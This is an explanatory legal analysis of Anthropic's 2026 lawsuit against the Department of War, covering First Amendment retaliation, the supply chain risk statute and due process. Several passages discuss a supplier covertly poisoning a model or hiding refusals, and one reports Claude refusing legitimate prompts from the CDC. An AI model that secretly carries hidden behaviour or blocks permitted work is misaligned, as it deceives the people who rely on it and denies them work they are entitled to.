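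The two cases overlapped, and the D.C. Circuit was moving quickly, with oral argument set for May 19. The government argued that a decision there might narrow the questions before the Ninth Circuit or "obviate the need" for it to rule, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026). On April 27, the Ninth Circuit agreed to pause the appeal and told the government to file a motion proposing next steps within 21 days after the D.C. Circuit case was resolved. Lin later said both sides had requested the pause.

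The pause applied only to the appeal. Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026) reported on April 24 that Lin would let the San Francisco case continue in the meantime. The preliminary injunction therefore remained in force until she issued her final judgment on August 27, and no appeals court ruled on it before then.

That judgment included a permanent injunction. When a permanent injunction replaces a preliminary one, there is normally little left to decide in an appeal over the preliminary one, because the losing side can challenge the final judgment instead. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the Ninth Circuit appeal as ongoing in October 2026, after the D.C. Circuit had ruled for the Pentagon.

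## Why did the judge find that Anthropic was probably being punished for its speech?

Under the First Amendment, officials may not use government power to punish people for what they say, though the government can argue back when a company criticizes it and can choose suppliers that share its views. In March, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the measures against Anthropic "classic" First Amendment retaliation. At that stage, she only had to find that Anthropic would probably prove retaliation. In August, on a fuller record, she ruled that it had.

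### The retaliation test

In the Ninth Circuit, someone who claims retaliation must show three things:

- They said or did something that the First Amendment protects.
- The government's response would discourage a person of "ordinary firmness" from continuing.
- The speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in the response, though it need not have been the only one.

If the claimant shows all three, the government has to prove that it would have taken the same measures anyway for a legitimate reason, even if its officials were furious about the criticism. Lin stressed that proving it could have taken them is not enough. Lawyers call this but-for causation, because the question is whether the measures would have happened but for the speech.

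### What Anthropic said, and whom the measures would deter

Lin readily found that Anthropic's speech was protected. The First Amendment gives its strongest protection to speech on matters of public concern, and the use of AI in war and surveillance, which Amodei discussed in his January essay and his February 26 statement, is plainly such a matter.

The government did not dispute that the measures would deter an ordinary speaker from speaking. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about associating with it, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled. Thirty-seven people who work on AI told Lin that the measures were also discouraging professional debate about the risks of the most advanced systems.

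The test for retaliation is whether the government's actions would deter an ordinary speaker, so a company can win even if it was determined or wealthy enough to keep speaking, as Anthropic did. In its April order, published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the D.C. Circuit wrote that Anthropic had not shown that the government's actions had chilled its speech during the litigation. But that court was considering a different question, whether the company needed emergency protection.

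### The evidence of motive

Motive is usually hard to prove because officials rarely write down an unlawful reason, but Trump and Hegseth announced the measures in posts that attacked Anthropic's opinions. Hegseth complained about the company's "rhetoric," accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology," and called its stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles." In *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Calvert (2026) argued that the two men had damaged their own case by posting messages that exposed their hostility to Anthropic's views when they could have just ended the contract.

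Trump and Hegseth also accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this as a complaint about public pressure, because the private talks had been cordial and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. This is one of the weaker steps in her reasoning, because Trump's complaint about the company's terms of service and Hegseth's about "veto power" sound more like objections to the contract.

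The Michael memo is harder for the government to explain, because Michael listed Anthropic's hostility in the press as one reason the risk had grown. He also cited Amodei's public statements and the company's decision to "publicly spat" with the Pentagon as grounds for distrust. Because Michael did not rely on the refusal alone, Lin did not have to infer from insults that speech had influenced the decision.

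Lin arguably overstated how much Anthropic's speech influenced the designation. She wrote that Michael found a supply chain risk "principally" because of the company's public relations and its conduct in the press. But in his memo, he first cited Anthropic's contract terms and its alleged demand for an approval role. The memo is therefore very good evidence that speech was a substantial factor, but weaker evidence that it was the deciding one.

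In August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also considered the fact that Hegseth had announced the designation before the formal process began. Lin thought this made little sense unless the aim was to make a quick public example of Anthropic.

### Is refusing a contract term speech?

The government's first defense was that it had responded to Anthropic's conduct. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Justice Department lawyers wrote in their March filing that Trump acted only after the company refused to lift its restrictions, and that this refusal "is conduct, not protected speech." They warned that treating it as speech would extend the First Amendment to every commercial transaction.

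The law professor Michael Dorf largely agreed that the refusal itself was not speech. In Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), he imagined a company that sells humane animal traps to the National Park Service under a contract that allows their use only for moving wolves and coyotes to new habitats. The agency asks for the right to use the traps for any lawful purpose, and the company refuses because it suspects that the agency wants to kill the animals to please ranchers. Dorf argued that if the government then penalizes the company, it is retaliating against a refusal to take part in something the company considers wrong, and that this refusal is not speech even if the company explains its principles at length.

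Dorf thought Anthropic could still win by proving that officials had also punished it for what it said. He called the insults in the posts "essentially admissions" that the company's opinions were at least part of what bothered the administration. That would make speech a substantial factor, but the government might still have acted without that motive.

Other commentators argued that the refusal was itself expressive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared Anthropic's choices in training Claude to a human editor's decisions in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, and said the Pentagon had punished the company for refusing to change those choices. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) explored a related argument based on *303 Creative v. Elenis*. In that case, the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create custom wedding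 websites with a message she disagreed with.

These arguments would be stronger if the Pentagon had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude. The two restrictions were only contract terms, and a government lawyer told Lin in July that the department had never asked for a special model.

In March, Lin found it sufficient that Anthropic had taken the dispute public, so she did not decide whether private contract negotiations alone could count as protected speech. In August, the government still argued that "no speech or expressive conduct" was at issue. Lin held that Anthropic was engaging in protected speech when it told the Pentagon about its limits and the reasons for them, in private as well as in public. She cited *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public sector union's contract negotiations as a matter of great public concern.

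The judge's ruling is compatible with Dorf's distinction, since a company that explains a refusal is speaking even if the refusal itself is conduct. But the ruling makes the distinction less useful to the government, because few companies turn down a large customer without saying why.

### The wrong counterfactual question

The government's second defense was that Anthropic's speech had not caused the measures against it. Its lawyers pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the measures came only after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. They argued that the government would not have taken the measures if the company had agreed.

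Lin asked what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to sign the contract but said nothing in public. She said the government was asking "the wrong question" by considering what would have happened if Anthropic had signed but kept criticizing the government.

| | Did Anthropic accept "all lawful uses"? | Did it criticize the Pentagon publicly? | Would the measures have followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
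| What happened | No | Yes | They did |
| The government's comparison in March | Yes | Yes | No, according to the government |
| Lin's comparison | No | No | The government had to prove that they would |

Even if the government was right that its comparison showed the measures depended on Anthropic's refusal, they could also have depended on its criticism. Suppose the Pentagon would have tolerated a critic that signed the contract, and would have quietly replaced a company that refused without criticizing it, but would have punished a company that both refused and criticized it. Then the speech would have been a but-for cause of the punishment.

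Lin thought that if Anthropic had refused quietly, the Pentagon would only have stopped using Claude, since it had accepted the same restrictions for about a year. She also relied on the scale of the response, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to keep control of its own operations.

By the summer, the government had turned to the right question, arguing that the Pentagon would have "assessed the same risk" if Anthropic had refused without making any public statements. Lin answered that nobody in the record had called the company untrustworthy or mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government pointed to an earlier email in which Michael wrote about the need for trust, but in it he was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

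The government also argued that officials who were angry about Anthropic's speech would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements. Lin thought the continued talks suggested the opposite. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft and wrote that they were "very close here." Lin reasoned that if the Pentagon was nearly satisfied with the contract language, the publicity was a more likely reason for the punishment.

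### Can the refusal and the publicity be separated?

The government's best evidence is Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum, because he tied the threat of a designation to the contract term and not to Anthropic's public statements. Lin emphasized that the measures came the day after Amodei's February 26 statement, but they also came on the day Hegseth had set in advance.

Lin answered that the threat came only after the dispute had reached the press. That is true, but by then the two sides had also been negotiating for months without agreement, so the timing alone fits either punishment for speech or a response to the failed negotiations.

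The argument from scale also has a gap. The breadth of the measures suggests that the government wanted to punish Anthropic, but it could have been punishing the company's refusal rather than its speech. Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, so he had a reason to punish a supplier that refused it, as a warning to others. Like the penalties in Dorf's example, that would be retaliation for conduct, which might violate procurement law or due process without violating the right to free speech.

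The best reply to this objection is the Michael memo's passages about the press, which show that Michael was thinking about more than the refusal. The burden of proof also favors Anthropic, because under the retaliation test the government loses if it cannot prove that it would have done the same thing had Amodei refused in silence. That is hard to establish because his February 26 statement was both a refusal and a public criticism.

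In August, however, Lin had to be more certain than in March. She could grant summary judgment, which decides a claim without a trial, only if the evidence left no genuine dispute about any important fact. Causation is a question of fact, and an appeals court might think the ultimatum was enough to put it in dispute. According to Parloff's (2026) live Lawfare account of the July 30 hearing, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, both sides had agreed that the case was ready for a final decision on the written record.

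### The federal unions' case

The most difficult precedent for Anthropic was the Ninth Circuit's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, issued on February 26, 2026, and amended in June. In March 2025, Trump had signed an executive order that removed collective bargaining rights at many agencies on national security grounds. Six unions, representing about 800,000 federal workers, sued for retaliation. They relied on a White House fact sheet complaining that some unions had "declared war on President Trump's agenda." A district judge blocked the order, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction.

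The appeals court applied the same test that Lin later used. It assumed that the unions could make an initial case of retaliation, but ruled for the government on but-for causation, concluding that Trump would have issued the order anyway. The order itself showed no hostility to the unions' speech. The fact sheet, read as a whole, was mostly about national security, and a memorandum to agencies explained how union contracts interfered with it, for instance by making it harder to remove poor performers.

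Lin distinguished the unions' case from Anthropic's on two grounds. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic in the same posts that imposed the measures, whereas the White House had put its hostile remarks about the unions in an accompanying document. In her view, the government had also offered no legitimate security reason for such broad measures against Anthropic.

Her first ground is stronger for the posts than for the formal designation. Hegseth's letter under § 3252 used the statute's neutral language, and the complaints about the press were in the Michael memo that supported it. A critic could compare the letter to Trump's executive order and the memo to the fact sheet, but the memo's hostile passages are harder to dismiss as stray remarks because it contains the Pentagon's entire analysis of the risk.

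Lin's second ground conflicts somewhat with the Ninth Circuit's approach. The unions had argued that Trump's order covered agencies with no meaningful security role, much as Lin pointed to the National Endowment for the Arts. The appeals judges refused to infer retaliation from that, saying a president might have various reasons for including only some agencies. But a statute expressly allowed Trump to exclude agencies from collective bargaining, while the government's own lawyer knew of no law that authorized Hegseth's contractor ban.

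Judge John Owens agreed with the ruling for the government but warned against reading too much into it. He noted that the district judge in that case had not considered but-for causation and that a fuller record might lead to a different result. Lin considered but-for causation in March, and again in August when she had the administrative record.

### How far courts defer on national security

Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but said they do not owe it deference on how to interpret the First Amendment. She relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court said that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role." The Ninth Circuit had cited the same decision when it gave Trump some deference in the unions' case.

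The two uses are consistent because courts usually give weight to officials' predictions about danger but decide for themselves what the Constitution forbids. Anthropic's case was difficult because Lin had to decide whether officials sincerely feared sabotage, and a judge who defers heavily to their account of the danger will rarely find that they had another motive. Lin tested that account against what the officials had said and done.

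The D.C. Circuit was more accepting, finding in September that Hegseth had not exceeded his constitutional authority when he made the Section 4713 designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The Pickering balancing test

The government has more control over the speech of people who work for it than over the speech of the general public. *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968) involved a teacher fired for criticizing a school board. The Supreme Court balanced the teacher's interest in speaking on public matters against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. In 1996, the Court extended this approach to independent contractors.

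The *Pickering* test could have helped the Pentagon, since it lets the government admit that it acted because of someone's speech and still win if its own interest outweighs the speaker's. The government might, for example, end a contract because a supplier's public statements had destroyed the trust that the work required.

But the government's lawyer first raised *Pickering* at the March 24 hearing, and neither side had addressed it in its briefs. Lin treated the argument as waived, meaning the government had lost the right to make it by waiting too long. She added that the government would have failed the test anyway because it had said nothing about how to balance the interests.

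By July, the government had prepared the argument properly. Parloff reported that its lawyer, James Harlow, built on the Michael memo's point about trust by contrasting AI with a rifle, which a buyer can take apart and inspect. Harlow argued that officials may treat a company's statements as evidence of what it intends to do.

The Pentagon could surely exclude a supplier that announced plans to sabotage military software, even though the announcement was speech. But Lin found that the government had identified no basis for believing that Anthropic had tried to interfere with operations or planned to. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, argued that a real saboteur would promise the Pentagon anything it wanted and would not draw attention to itself by taking a public stand on principle.

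The government also cited a leaked message in which Amodei told employees that much of what the Pentagon and OpenAI were saying about their new agreement was "straight up lies." But the government's own index dated the article about the message March 4, the day after the designation. Lin saw no sign that officials knew about the message when they made their decision.

Lin ruled in August that *Pickering* did not apply, because the government had used its sovereign power over the public, not just its powers as a customer. Ending a contract affects only the supplier, but Hegseth had also tried to stop other companies from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin also thought he and Trump had attacked the company publicly to deter others. When she asked at the hearing about a hypothetical billboard warning people not to do business with a drone company, Harlow agreed that this would be closer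 to sovereign or regulatory power.

She then applied the test anyway and reached the same result. Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of AI, which is a matter of public concern. She found that the measures went far beyond what could be justified by the "undisputedly hypothetical risk" that Anthropic might secretly poison its model. She also thought the Pentagon's other dealings with Anthropic contradicted its stated fears.

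The decision to judge all three measures together may be the hardest part of this ruling to defend. Harlow argued that Trump and Hegseth had different powers and that Lin should assess each action separately. Mongan replied that the measures were too entangled to separate because they had come within days of each other, and Lin agreed to consider them as a whole. Taken alone, the Section 3252 designation looks more like a customer's decision, since its legal effect was to exclude Anthropic from supplying national security systems. An appeals court that considered it separately might well apply *Pickering*. The government would then have to show that its security interest outweighed Anthropic's right to speak, but its only analysis from the time is a memo in which Michael treated press criticism as part of the danger.

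## Did Anthropic fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk?

Whatever their motives, officials could use § 3252 against Anthropic only if the company posed a supply chain risk as Congress defined the term. Lin found in March that it probably did not, and ruled in August that it did not. She thought a supplier that openly refuses a contract term is not a saboteur. The harder questions were whether Anthropic could do anything to Claude that would damage a military system, and whether officials had any reason to think it would.

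### The words of the definition

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a national security system in order to spy on it or to deny, disrupt or degrade its use. The act can come at any stage, from design and manufacturing to installation and maintenance.

Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on "unreasonably restrictive terms," and that this "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk." But the statute requires an adversary to deny use of a system by sabotaging or subverting it. A contractual ban denies the Pentagon some uses of a product without changing the system.

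Section 3252 does not define "adversary." The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services, terrorists, and "other hostile elements," a phrase that could include Americans. In March, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California assumed "without deciding" that a domestic company can be an adversary. In August, she again relied on Anthropic's conduct, not its nationality. An American company that planted malicious code in a weapons system might therefore qualify as an adversary.

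Lin rejected the government's explanation of how Anthropic had become an adversary. She understood its lawyer to have argued at the March hearing that any vendor who questions or pushes back on the Pentagon becomes an adversary, and she called that position "deeply troubling." By July, the government was making a more careful argument. According to Parloff, Harlow said officials could weigh everything they knew about a company, including its public statements, to judge whether it saw itself as a partner or an adversary.

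"Sabotage" and "maliciously" both imply an intent to harm. Michael borrowed the statute's wording when he warned that someone with privileged access could poison Claude's training data "to maliciously introduce unwanted function." Section 3252 plainly covers that. Anthropic would clearly be a supply chain risk if it secretly trained a model to give American forces false coordinates, but Michael lacked evidence that it might do such a thing.

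"Otherwise subvert" is the broadest phrase in the list and the most favorable to the government. Lin did not analyze it separately. She read the whole list as describing "covert acts or hacks" and found it "difficult to understand" how a company could sabotage a computer system by announcing restrictions on its use. She also cited the 2010 Senate report, which warned of "counterfeit or malicious code and other defects introduced by suppliers." Her reading is consistent with how courts usually limit a general phrase at the end of a list to things like the specific items before it.

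The definition does not contain the word "covert," though, and secrecy is an imperfect test of sabotage. A supplier that openly threatened to disable a missile system and then did so would surely be a saboteur. A stronger argument for Lin's conclusion is that Anthropic's terms did not interfere with any system.

The government had a better textual argument in the word "may." The statute covers the risk that someone may sabotage a system, so the Pentagon does not have to wait until someone has done so. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way in negotiations. They added that such predictions fall within the military's expertise and that Lin's review should be "most deferential." She answered that even with the greatest deference, officials needed some "articulable basis to suspect" covert sabotage.

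### Could Anthropic reach Claude inside a military system?

A large language model is essentially an enormous file of numbers. Training sets those numbers, and using the model does not change them. Anthropic gives the file to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and a defense contractor then runs it in a classified cloud. Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector business, described these systems as "air-gapped," meaning cut off from outside networks. He told the court that once Claude is running there, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.

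Anthropic also cannot watch how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, since it sees neither the Pentagon's prompts nor the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic said it could not operate or access any tool that monitors the model while it runs, and that in practice it could influence Claude only before the Pentagon deployed it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) summed up the filing as saying that the company had no "kill switch."

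The officials who recommended the designation had pointed to Anthropic's "ability and necessity to continuously update" its product. That description does not fit Claude in a classified system, because Anthropic cannot patch a model overnight the way a company can patch a phone app. It has to train a new model, which then completely replaces the old one.

The new model also needs the Pentagon's approval. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and give it prompts that imitate real tasks. They compare its answers with those of people and with the results they expect from such a model. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations and only responds to feedback. The Pentagon tested the June and November 2025 updates extensively before deploying them. The government has not disputed that the Pentagon decides when any future model goes into service.

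Ramasamy answered Michael's warning about "drift" by saying that a deployed model does not change or degrade on its own. A fixed model can still become less useful as the world changes, because it lacks information about recent events. This happens to every company's models without any action by the supplier.

Almost all of this evidence came from Anthropic's own employees, who had an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems, so they were in the best position to contradict it, and they did not. Michael responded to Ramasamy on March 24 but did not dispute what Ramasamy had said about access. At the hearing that afternoon, Hamilton said he was unaware of any evidence that Anthropic could modify Claude without the Pentagon's consent. He said the department, which had declared the company an unacceptable threat three weeks earlier, was still conducting an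 audit to find out.

In August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government did not claim the audit had found any wrongdoing. By then, the government's lawyers had used Ramasamy's description of the testing in their own arguments, which made it harder for them to call him unreliable.

### Shaping the next model

On March 17, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, after reading Ramasamy's account, he discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude. By summer, the government said that Anthropic's real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and described the threat as "model poisoning," meaning corrupting a model before delivery.

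This change hurt the memo's credibility, because Michael's main warning had been about interference during operations, but it also gave the government a better argument. Anthropic cannot tamper with a Claude model already deployed in a classified system, but it trains the next one. It chooses the training data and decides what the model should refuse to do, and the Pentagon cannot discover those choices by inspecting the model's weights.

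Harlow made the fullest case for this concern at the July 30 hearing. According to Parloff, Harlow said nothing prevented Anthropic from adopting new policy positions and building them into a model as guardrails, with or without telling the Pentagon. The department needs the latest models, so it would face the same worry with each new one. Lin asked whether drones were really so different, since any shipment might contain a hidden component that made the drones destroy themselves. Harlow replied that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would hardware, or even ordinary software.

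Testing reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because testers see only how a model responds to the prompts they try and might miss behavior that appears in rare circumstances. Lin wrote in August that the Pentagon tests Claude on the scenarios in which it plans to use the model, and that the government had offered no evidence that those tests would miss a vulnerability. The government lost this point because it presented no such evidence, and the officials who made the designation had not discussed testing at all.

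Suppose Anthropic trained the next version of Claude Gov to refuse any request to search Americans' location records in bulk. If the company told the Pentagon, officials could reject the model, and Anthropic would not have subverted anything. But if it hid the refusal and promised there was none, the government would have a strong argument that Anthropic had introduced an unwanted function, even if its motives were moral. Anthropic might reply that it had not acted "maliciously," but secretly disabling part of a customer's intelligence system looks a lot like subversion.

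The government's theory therefore fits the statute in principle. What it needed was a reason to expect Anthropic to conceal something.

The Pentagon was also concerned more broadly about depending on a supplier that disagrees with its missions. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that a company can influence what a military does without any authority over it. The company can build refusals into its model, release a version that behaves differently, or threaten to withdraw the product once the military relies on it. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but it describes the Pentagon's practical problem better than the language of sabotage does.

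Wei and Shu proposed making suppliers replaceable. The military would keep the right to stay on one version of a model or go back to an earlier one, and could swap in a competitor's product. Its own systems, not the supplier's model, would control which outputs could lead to action.

After the August ruling, Thayer (2026) made a similar complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argued that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses." That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but § 3252 deals with uncertainty about sabotage and subversion, and Wei and Shu stressed that the kinds of influence they described "do not require malign intent."

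### The incidents the Pentagon cited

The government pointed to three incidents as evidence that Anthropic might interfere with its work. The December 4 remark, that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions, comes closest to the veto officials feared. Michael later said this was what he meant by an "approval role" in his memo.

Such an arrangement could have delayed an officer during an operation. But Anthropic was offering a way around its own restriction, and it said it had proposed contract language that expressly disclaimed any authority over military operations. If the officer had gone ahead without calling, Anthropic could not have known or stopped Claude. The Pentagon kept negotiating for three months after the remark.

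The Anthropic executive's question to a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an operation is harder to assess because the public record contains little about it. Lin pointed out in August that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the work, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else.

Harlow told her in July that he could not discuss the exact question in public, but that it was about whether it was right to use Anthropic's technology in the operation. He said the contractor had also become concerned. He thought the question revealed a corporate moral judgment that Anthropic might build into a future model. Mongan replied that one executive's question to an outside company did not make Anthropic an adversary, especially after Amodei's assurances to the Pentagon.

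If Harlow described the question correctly, officials had some reason to ask Anthropic what its executive meant. But a company planning to interfere secretly would have had little reason to raise its concerns with a Pentagon contractor. S&P Global reported that Lin wondered at the March hearing why questioning how things work would make anyone suspect that Anthropic "might build in a kill switch."

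The refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are the only example in which Claude blocked a government agency's work. Harlow argued that they showed how a guardrail could interfere with a permitted use, and that the same failure in a military system could endanger troops and civilians. That is a reasonable concern about reliability. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests about diseases, for example, could easily make it refuse some legitimate ones from a public health agency.

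But the agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic makes Claude Gov partly to avoid such refusals. Lin also saw no sign of malice. The incident shows that a supplier's safeguards can accidentally fail a government customer, which is different from the sabotage by a supplier that § 3252 addresses.

### Whether distrust was enough

In her August order, Lin wrote that the government had conceded that Claude was "no riskier to the national security" than any other black box AI model. Later in the order, she wrote more cautiously that the government did not claim that any "technological capabilities unique to Anthropic" had driven its assessment. Either way, the technology did not set Anthropic apart from Google or OpenAI, which left the Pentagon's claim that it could not trust the company.

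Section 3252 is about adversaries, so it matters who the vendor is. The Pentagon would be right to treat a model from a hostile intelligence service differently from an identical model made by a company it trusted, because a buyer who is less able to inspect a product has to rely more on the seller's honesty. Lin observed that many technology vendors could slip an unwanted function into their products, but that does not settle the matter as easily as she sometimes implied.

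Lin's stronger point was that the Pentagon had not explained its "inferential leap" from Anthropic's conduct to sabotage. Besides the refusal and the three incidents, Harlow cited the company's decision to make the negotiations public, an internal message hostile to the Pentagon's leaders, and Michael's concerns about how the company protected classified details. Most of this shows that Anthropic openly disagreed with the Pentagon, but none of it shows that the company had deceived the Pentagon about what Claude would do.

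Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have quietly signed. That is a strong argument that the company wasn't already planning sabotage, but a weaker answer to the government's theory that it might turn to sabotage after losing the dispute, because a company could start out honest and become resentful. Lin thought such a turn would be "a surprising culmination" to months of cordial negotiations.

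The government also had trouble explaining why signing would have made Anthropic trustworthy. In March, it said it would not have taken the measures if the company had accepted "all lawful uses." By the summer, it said it feared hidden changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights." Signing would not have made Claude easier to inspect, and a company that signed under threat might have had more reason to resist secretly than one free to refuse.

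Officials could answer that signing would have shown that Anthropic accepted the military's authority. But then the company's trustworthiness would have depended largely on whether it agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Lin warned that this reading would let the Secretary designate any supplier he found "too arrogant or difficult" to trust. The statute allows an exclusion only when it is "necessary to protect national security," and she thought that requirement would mean very little if distrust alone could satisfy it.

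The Pentagon could also have removed Claude from its national security systems through ordinary procurement, with Anthropic's help. The government replied that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, since a defense firm might build Claude into its own products. Lin answered that Michael had never mentioned this problem in his memo. She also cited a rule that bars contractors from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to companies the government has suspended or debarred.

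That rule only partly answers the objection. The Pentagon would first have had to suspend, debar, or propose to debar Anthropic, and the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include some versions of Claude. Anthropic identified a more direct method in its D.C. Circuit brief, which is for an agency to remove a subcontractor by negotiating a change to the main contract. That would be slower than a single designation if many contractors used Claude, but it would not require the Pentagon to call the company a potential saboteur.

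Distrust could support a designation if the Pentagon had evidence that Anthropic was hiding something, such as an undisclosed refusal in a delivered model or a false answer to the department's testers. The Pentagon had the models, its tests of two updates and its own audit, but it cited no such evidence from any of them.

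## Did the government follow the required procedures?

Even an official with good reason to distrust a supplier has to follow certain steps before excluding it. The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to reply before it takes someone's liberty or property, and § 3252 and the Pentagon's regulations add further requirements. In March, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had probably violated the Constitution, the statute and the regulations. In August, she ruled that it had, and rejected its argument that its mistakes under § 3252 were harmless.

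### Anthropic's liberty interest

Courts read "liberty" in the Fifth Amendment to include the freedom to pursue a line of work without unreasonable government interference. Under a rule lawyers call "stigma-plus," due process applies when the government damages a reputation and also takes away a legal right or status. An insult from an official does not violate that freedom if it damages only a reputation.

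In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), for example, a state law let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them liquor. The Supreme Court held that people who were both disgraced and legally restricted in this way were entitled to due process. In 1980, the D.C. Circuit reached a similar result for Old Dominion Dairy, which could not get government contracts after an official decided that it "lacked integrity."

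Lin thought Anthropic was in much the same position, because the government had called it a security risk and cut it off from federal work. The government replied in March that Anthropic still had private customers, so it was not completely shut out of its trade, but Lin answered that the exclusion did not have to be complete.

By the summer, the government was citing news reports about Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that it had suffered no stigma. In her August order, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave these reports little weight because they described the months after her injunction had halted the measures. She also relied on a narrower loss, the right to be considered for government contracts on the same terms as everyone else, which a company can lose even if the rest of its business is growing.

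The D.C. Circuit had used the same reasoning nine days earlier in a case about Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies." The label hurt Hesai's reputation and made it automatically ineligible for certain government contracts, and the court held that this was enough. The decision helps Anthropic because Lin described the Section 3252 designation too broadly when she wrote that it made the company "permanently ineligible to be a defense contractor or subcontractor." Elsewhere in the order, she limited its legal effect to national security systems, but that narrower exclusion would still count under *Hesai*.

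### What notice would have achieved

To decide what procedure the government owes, courts use a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the procedure used will produce a mistake, and the value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the burden that more procedure would impose

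Lin thought that Anthropic's reputation, its eligibility for federal work, and national security were all important. She therefore focused on whether notice would have prevented a mistake and how much of a burden it would have been.

Anthropic had some warning, since Hegseth had threatened a designation at the February 24 meeting. But he did not say what evidence the Pentagon had or hint that officials believed Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The company learned of that belief from the Michael memo, after it had sued.

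That belief was the main technical argument in the memo, and Lin found that it rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how Claude works. Once the government disclosed the memo in court, it took only a week for Anthropic to answer and for Michael to drop the claim. If that exchange had come before the designation, Hegseth would have had a more accurate account of the risk.

The government argued that Anthropic could challenge the decision afterward, by asking the Pentagon to reconsider within 30 days or by going to court. But the offer to reconsider applied only to the formal designation. Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's gave the company any way to appeal within the government. A hearing after the announcement also protects a company's reputation less than one before it, because customers will already have reacted.

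In August, Lin compared the Section 3252 designation to the designation of foreign terrorist organizations. In those cases, the D.C. Circuit had held that the government must notify the organization, disclose the unclassified material it plans to rely on, and allow at least a written reply, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. Lin saw no principled reason to treat Anthropic differently. Following these steps would have been a small burden for the Pentagon, since it would not have had to hold a trial or reveal classified evidence.

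The government also pointed out that § 3252 lets the Secretary withhold the reasons for an exclusion, and argued that due process was "then satisfied." Lin answered that an agency can comply with a statute and still violate the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit reached the same conclusion in 2001 about the terrorist designation of the National Council of Resistance of Iran. The government had no evidence that a need for secrecy had kept it from notifying Anthropic. In March, it filed everything publicly except a vendor's report, which it asked to seal to protect the vendor's business interests.

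### The argument from urgency

The government can sometimes act first and hold a hearing later. For example, warning a suspected terrorist group before freezing its money would give the group time to move it. The Pentagon argued that it had to act quickly in this case because Anthropic's growing "hostility in negotiations" suggested the company might change Claude's safeguards without permission. Michael had also mentioned active military operations in his memo, and a failure during one could have killed people.

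Lin found "no evidence of exigency whatsoever." The Pentagon had used Claude for about a year under the same two restrictions, and Hegseth had allowed up to six months to remove it. In her view, the only urgency was "self-imposed," because Hegseth had set the February 27 deadline.

The year of use shows that the restrictions were not an emergency, but it does not fully rebut the government's claim that the new danger was Anthropic's hostility. The phase-out isn't conclusive either, since a military might need months to replace a tool it considers dangerous. But the phase-out makes the lack of notice hard to defend, because Claude was going to stay in Pentagon systems for months and a week's delay to hear from Anthropic would have added little risk. The government also couldn't argue that it had to avoid alerting a saboteur, because Hegseth announced his decision on social media while Claude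 was still in use.

By August, the government was concerned that Anthropic might tamper with future models. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new model, so it could wait until it had heard from the company.

The D.C. Circuit reached a different conclusion about the Pentagon's separate designation under Section 4713. In April, it called the question of what is urgent enough to skip that law's usual notice "novel and difficult," NTD reported. In September, it ruled that the Pentagon had not violated Anthropic's due process rights, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. That ruling does not directly decide whether the Section 3252 designation was lawful, but the government can use it to attack Lin's reasoning on appeal.

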